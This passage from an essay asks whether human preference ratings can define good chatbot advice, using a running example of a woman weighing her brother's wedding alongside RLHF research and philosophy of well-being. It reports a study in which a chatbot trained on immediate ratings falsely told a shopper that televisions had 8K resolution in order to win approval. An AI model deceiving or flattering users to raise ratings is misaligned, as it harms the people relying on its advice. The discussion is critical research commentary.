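The long-term question is more likely to work with a large panel, where random errors average out, than with one or two raters per reply.

Outside raters also can't get better at predicting, because they never hear what happened to Nora. Researchers could ask for predictions they can check, such as the chance that she and her brother will be speaking six months after she reads a given reply. They could then follow up with some recipients to find out which raters predict well, and give those raters' votes more weight.

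People who advise others at work, such as teachers and therapists, may be better at judging long-term help because they sometimes see how things turn out. Neither paper tests this, since neither had people without such experience rate the same replies. Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Ashton Anderson worked on both papers, so a replication by another team would be especially useful.

### Rating advice after its consequences

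Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose changing when raters give their verdict. They point out that someone who has just read a reply predicts the future partly from what the reply told them. The difference between rating in foresight and in hindsight is roughly this:

- A foresight rating measures the value of the outcome that the person expects after reading the reply.
- A hindsight rating measures the value of the outcome that follows from what the person does.

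An adviser can raise the foresight rating by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic. Unfounded optimism doesn't raise the hindsight rating, and may lower it by leading to a bad decision.

The test used a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers on three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shoppers had to ask about them. Buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

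When the training used ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the average score fell below zero, meaning the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase said that none did. This kind of training raised both satisfaction and the score. Training on immediate ratings had the same bad effect in tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

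In training, language models played the shoppers and raters and simulated the outcomes. The researchers report that hindsight training also improved both outcomes and satisfaction in a study with human participants. This is cleaner evidence that training on satisfaction can harm people than the withdrawn ChatGPT update is, because the researchers changed only the feedback and knew which purchases were good.

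They would not know this in Nora's case. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but a simulation of the wedding would be a language model's guess at how her brother will react, based on her side of the story. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulation can still work, because its errors don't depend on what the adviser tells the user. So an adviser would gain nothing by assuring Nora that her brother is about to apologize.

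But the adviser could still gain by recommending whatever the simulation is too optimistic about. If the simulated families always make up within a year, staying home will always look harmless, and the adviser will learn to recommend it too often.

Waiting for real consequences avoids the simulation's errors but is slow. By the time Nora has had a year to judge the advice, the company will probably have replaced the model that gave it. Her verdict would also depend on luck. Luck averages out over thousands of users, but their mistakes about what helped them may not. In the UK trial, people were about as likely to credit advice about hobbies with making them feel better as they were to credit advice about their problems.

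### Letting users choose an adviser that may disagree with them

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to train and evaluate at least one opt-in mode for long-term well-being, while keeping ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarizing.

They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. Developers could reward features of a reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could compare whole conversations by their results, including whether users came to regret a decision, which requires asking them days or weeks afterwards. The two cheaper signals are still predictions, so developers would need some follow-ups to check them.

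One objection is that follow-ups are unreliable and intrusive, since a company would have to ask how Nora's family is doing. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and want follow-ups to be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which can also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good reason to be unhappy with current practice, but it doesn't show that voluntary follow-ups would produce data good enough for training.

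Anderson and colleagues argue that a company can't simply add a "coach" button and leave the training alone, because training for approval will keep counteracting the button's instructions. The Olmo results give this some support, because telling the model to think about what the person most needed, including challenge, didn't improve its rankings.

The worry about paternalism is harder to answer, because a company that trains for well-being has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues would let users opt in and overrule the chatbot, and would have it give a short reason, tied to the user's goals, whenever it pushes back. They concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and say that someone should audit these too.

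This answer works well when the disagreement is explicit. If Nora has said that she misses the Sunday calls, a chatbot that reminds her of them is not imposing its values. The answer works less well for tendencies the model learned in training. If training rewarded the chatbot when users stayed close to their families, it might favor reconciliation in every conversation, and Nora could not overrule a tendency she hadn't noticed. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode aims at, so that she would at least know to look for it.

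We also don't know how many people would choose such a mode. In a survey in *When AI Gives Advice*, 148 undergraduates imagined messaging a chatbot about a personal problem and ranked an ordinary chatbot, a warm "friend" and a structured "coach". Only a minority put the coach first, whether they trusted AI a little or a lot. Students with more trust tended to prefer the friend, and those with less preferred the ordinary chatbot. They had not tried any of the three, and the description of the coach mentioned goal-oriented guidance but not disagreement. Still, people who turn on a challenging mode may be those who already welcome criticism.

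A company could find out by offering the mode to a random half of its users and comparing how the two halves were doing months later, including people who were offered the mode but never turned it on. This would measure the benefit of the offer without forcing a coach on anyone. If few people accepted, the company would need a very large trial to detect any benefit.

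## Whether preference can define good advice or only indicate it

If better advice simply is the advice people prefer, a vote can't be wrong, and it isn't worth the trouble to follow up with recipients or ask raters about long-term help. This view sounds odd when the voters are strangers, but it comes from a more plausible idea, that each person has authority over her own good.

Nora's priest, her therapist and her best friend might disagree about what a sister owes a brother, and none of them could prove the others wrong. If one person's view has to settle the matter, Nora's has the best claim, because it is her life. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who held that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes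 a similar intuition, that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals "completely alien" to her own. If an adviser talks Nora into going for the sake of family harmony, and she never comes to care about family harmony, it is hard to see how the advice did her any good.

### Whose preference counts, and what it is about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds. Hedonists think pleasure is what matters. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

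Desire theories don't support defining good advice by raters' preferences, because they base what is good for Nora on what she wants for her own life, whereas a rater's vote shows which of two texts a stranger preferred. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. The simplest desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. A rater who hopes that Nora and her brother make up is in Parfit's position. Desire theorists can argue about whether the reconciliation would benefit the rater, but the rater's hope has no bearing on what is good for Nora.

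When Nora votes, she too is choosing between texts. She can prefer the reassuring reply even if her strongest wish for her family is to have her brother back. If the challenging reply is more likely to bring him back, a desire theorist should call it the better advice for her, even though she votes against it.

Desire theorists also disagree about which wants count. Some add up every satisfied want, giving more weight to stronger ones. Parfit objected that, on this view, he could improve your life by addicting you to a drug and supplying a dose every morning. A chatbot that taught Nora to crave reassurance every evening and then provided it would do something similar, and she might give it a thumbs-up each time. Parfit preferred theories that count only what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. Heathwood suggests counting only what a person finds truly appealing,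 not what she merely feels driven to get.

In *Well-Being and Time*, J. David Velleman argues that, whichever theory of well-being is true, the value of a life depends partly on how its events are related, so it isn't the sum of the value of its moments. If Nora had a miserable afternoon at the wedding, she couldn't tell that day whether it was the start of a reconciliation or just one more miserable afternoon.

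Some of Nora's wants may not concern her own good. Robert Adams pointed out that people sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for themselves to help someone else. If Nora goes only to spare her mother embarrassment, going may be what she most wants without being what is best for her.

### What Nora would want if she were fully informed

People often want things because they are missing a fact. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass, not knowing that it contains poison. Nora may be missing a fact too. Suppose her brother has written her an apology but lost the nerve to send it. If she knew, she might want to go.

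Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would want if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like, but he didn't accept this definition in the end. Richard Brandt later based a version of utilitarianism on the desires of a fully informed self.

James Griffin noticed a problem with giving people what they would want if they were fully informed. If he fully appreciated caviar, he might want it, but you would do him no favor by giving him some now, before he has acquired the taste. Similarly, if Nora understood her brother completely, she might be able to laugh at his insults and want to sit beside him at dinner, but as she is now, she would hate it.

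Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. Something is good for Nora if a fully informed version of her would want it for the actual Nora, who has a bad temper. This adviser might well tell her to go to the ceremony and leave before dinner.

Heathwood doubts that desire theorists need an informed self. He imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy one desire but frustrate many others, such as his desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. His actual desires are therefore enough to explain why the pie is bad for him overall. Similarly, staying home could give Nora what she wants this month but frustrate what she wants for the next ten years.

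On both Railton's and Heathwood's views, which advice is better depends on facts about Nora, her brother and what she will want later. A hundred raters could all be wrong about those facts, so their preferences are only evidence of which advice is better, even if Nora's own preferences determine what is good for her. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a paper on welfare economics, gives a similar role to people's reports of their own well-being. It bases welfare on people's choices and uses these reports to help work out what they would choose if correctly informed.

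### Whether an ideal adviser makes sense

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995) reviews the paper and explains two of Rosati's objections to ideal advisers.

One objection is that Nora may not care what her adviser wants for her. The adviser needs a lot of empathy to grasp how much an empty seat would hurt Nora's mother, and Nora may have little. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

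Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could do both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference between the two lives.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) asks how the adviser would find out what each life is like. If she lived them one after another, by the tenth she would have memories that Nora wouldn't have, so she wouldn't experience that life as Nora would. If she forgot each life before the next and recovered all her memories at the end, she might have many conflicting verdicts and no neutral way to choose among them. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limits we imagine away "play a fundamental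 role in shaping our capacity to value".

Velleman also argued against Brandt that a person can respond differently to the same facts depending on how she takes them in. Nora might want different things after watching a film of her childhood with her brother than after reading a list of the money he has borrowed, even if both are accurate.

Defenders of ideal advisers have several replies:

- Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only if the adviser must know everything. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Nora could come close to this on a calm day, after hearing her brother's side.
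- Some defenders accept rough comparisons. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes Stephen Campbell's argument that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. A reader of the summary adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, those lives may simply not be comparable.
- Others deny that the adviser has to live each life. Anton Tupa argues that knowing the facts about a life can be enough to judge it.
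- Sarch (2010) rejects the premise behind Rosati's first objection, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it.

The replies work better for a modest adviser than for a perfect one, but even a modest adviser needs a motive. A well-informed Nora might despise her ignorant self and wish her ill. We could require the adviser to want what is good for Nora, but as Heathwood says, this looks circular, because it defines Nora's good as whatever someone who wants her good would want for her.

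David Enoch, quoted by another reader of Gwern's summary, asks why we would want the adviser to be informed. We check a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, flat batteries wouldn't matter. Likewise, if Nora's preference made advice good, we would have no obvious reason to wait until she was calm and knew the facts. Insisting on those conditions suggests that her preference is only evidence that the advice is good.

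A desire theorist can answer that information shows people what they wanted all along. The thirsty man wanted water, not whatever was in the glass. This answer works less well for explaining why calm matters. Nora's anger may not give her any false belief about the wedding. If it only changes what she wants, we need some other reason to trust the calm Nora over the angry one.

### How close a crowd comes to an ideal adviser

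An ideal adviser would know how each choice turns out, understand Nora's values as she does, and want what is good for her. Outside raters have read one paragraph, have values of their own, and may want only to finish the task. Adding more raters doesn't solve this, because they still can't learn about an apology that her brother never sent. Condorcet's theorem supports adding raters only if each one is more likely than not to be right.

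Even raters who drew the best possible conclusions from Nora's paragraph would be advising the typical person who might have written it, and Nora may differ from that person.

A crowd has experience that a single adviser may lack. Out of a hundred adults, a few may have missed a sibling's wedding over a quarrel, and others may have gone reluctantly. They know how the decision looked ten years later. A vote mixes their knowledge with everyone else's guesses, so asking the people who faced the decision what happened would be more useful.

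### Hume's critics and Mill's experienced judges

Philosophers have long tried to identify whose preferences carry authority. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), held that beauty belongs to our feelings rather than to objects, but denied that everyone's taste is equally good. For him, the standard is the joint verdict of critics with five qualities: delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. He was writing about art, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he connected beauty closely with morality, so his list plausibly applies to advice too.

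Mill proposed a similar test for pleasures in *On Higher and Lower Pleasures*. He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that "all or almost all who have experience of both" decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. The table applies both men's requirements to Nora's replies.

| Requirement | What a good judge of Nora's replies would do | Ordinary outside rater |
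|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Notice that she never says what she said to her brother | May notice, but others can outvote her |
| Practice | Have judged a lot of advice, and read these replies more than once | Often new to the task and in a hurry |
| Comparison | Know how good advice on such quarrels can be | May see only two mediocre replies |
| Freedom from prejudice | Put aside her own family and take Nora's position | Has no stake in the quarrel, but may be thinking of her own brother |
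| Good sense | Judge how well each reply serves its purpose | Seldom knows whether the purpose is comfort or a decision |
| Experience of both (Mill) | Have both attended and missed a wedding during a family quarrel | Very unlikely |

Nora would be better than most raters at imagining her own position, but worse at setting aside prejudice. Professional advisers should have more practice, though they may lack the other qualities.

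Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Nora's omission is like the key. If it came out that she had called her brother a thief in front of their mother, the few raters who had suspected something would look like much better judges than the majority. Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel.

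In that story, the judges' verdict is evidence of something in the wine. But Hume also writes that the joint verdict of good critics "is the true standard of taste and beauty", which sounds more like a definition. On either reading, an unscreened crowd doesn't qualify, because Hume thought few people have all five qualities. He admitted that such critics are hard to identify, but called this a question of fact that people can argue about with evidence.

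He also allowed that tastes can differ without anyone being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Two good judges of advice could likewise differ, one preferring warmth and the other bluntness. But Nora needs advice in the tone that suits her temper, not theirs.

Mill's test is even harder for a rating study to pass. If 70% of raters choose a reply, that isn't the "almost all" Mill requires, and most of them probably haven't tried either course. Nobody can both attend and miss the same wedding, so the closest we could get to a qualified judge is someone who went to one sibling's wedding during a feud and stayed away from another's. If she preferred having gone only because she felt it was her duty, Mill wouldn't count her preference.

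### When recipients are content with bad advice

Even the recipient's settled approval may not show that advice was good. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe people who stop wanting what they can't have. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied this idea of adaptive preferences to deprived people, who may come to expect and want very little.

A woman whose family took her out of school at ten might say she has no wish to study. She asks a chatbot how to run her house on less money. One reply gives her a budget, and another gives her the same budget but also mentions a free evening class in reading. If she prefers the reply without the class, follows it, and is still content with it twenty years later, a follow-up study would count that advice as a success.

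A desire theorist might say that she would have wanted to take the class if she had known what reading is like. Perhaps she would, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning new facts from adapting to oppressive conditions. More information might not reverse a change in preference that didn't come from a mistake. Heathwood concedes that desire theories may be unable to explain why such cases seem unfortunate.

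An objective-list theorist can explain it easily, since being able to read is good for her whether or not she wants it. This also fits how people usually think about their own wants. Nora wants to be close to her brother because she thinks it would be good, and she doesn't think it good merely because she wants it. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) attributes to Griffin the view that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good.

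Heathwood replies that nearly everyone wants things like friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everybody. He finds it at least as plausible that they would do no good for someone who truly had no interest in them.

Adapting to circumstances isn't always bad. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted well, and no adviser should try to make her long for marathons again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones. It may help to ask whether someone took the lost option away and whether the person could still get it back. The runner can't regain the use of her legs, but a woman who can't read could still learn.

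Critics usually call objective lists paternalistic, because whoever writes the list seems to be deciding how others should live. One answer is that judging what is good for someone is different from making her do it. An adviser can mention the class and leave the choice to the woman, and an objective list can include making one's own decisions. Desire theorists face the same objection, since anyone who claims to know what a fully informed Nora would want can use that claim to overrule the actual Nora. Letting a hundred strangers' votes define what is good for her doesn't respect her authority either.

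This answer works better for a friend than for a chatbot used by millions. The woman can ignore a sentence about an evening class, but she can't consider an option the chatbot never mentions. That gives the people who decide what it mentions power over her, even if it never tells her what to do.

### Who may set the rules for a chatbot

A developer has to set general rules, such as whether a chatbot may encourage someone to cut off a relative after hearing one side of a quarrel. The public may have a right to a say in these rules even if its members are poor judges of Nora's life, just as a town can have the right to set a speed limit that is too low for a particular road. A therapist may judge Nora's situation correctly and still have no right to make rules for everyone.

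Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should treat votes as information about a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not as the goal itself. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Counting those votes equally might show what users would enjoy, but it wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should generate the stories. The writers of those stories also have a claim, and might deserve a veto. Nora's brother and mother likewise have an interest in how chatbots talk about absent relatives.

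Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standards should instead be negotiated by the people affected and should suit the system's role. They suggest that when someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It may also try to dissuade an angry person from doing harm. The noncommittal reply to Nora makes no claim about which option is best, but it also gives her no information to help her decide.

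Preference is more plausible as a definition of good rules like these than as a definition of what is good for Nora. If the people affected fairly agree to a rule, their agreement is part of what makes it legitimate, not just a sign that it is. But raters who choose between two replies haven't agreed to a rule. In most studies, nobody asks them what the rule should be, they don't hear each other's reasons, and people like Nora's mother aren't included.

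People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on rules should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and that people can use different assistants where the effects on others are small. Where people don't agree, they suggest following the rules people would hypothetically agree to. This has the same difficulty as appealing to ideal advisers, since somebody has to judge what people would accept in conditions that don't exist.

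Even a rule everyone agrees on can produce bad advice. Suppose the public fairly decides that chatbots should encourage siblings to reconcile, and Nora's brother has been violent toward her since childhood. The rule would be legitimate, but following it could put her in danger. The public could prevent some of these cases by making rules about how to advise instead of what to recommend, such as requiring a chatbot to ask whether someone is safe before it suggests calling a sibling.
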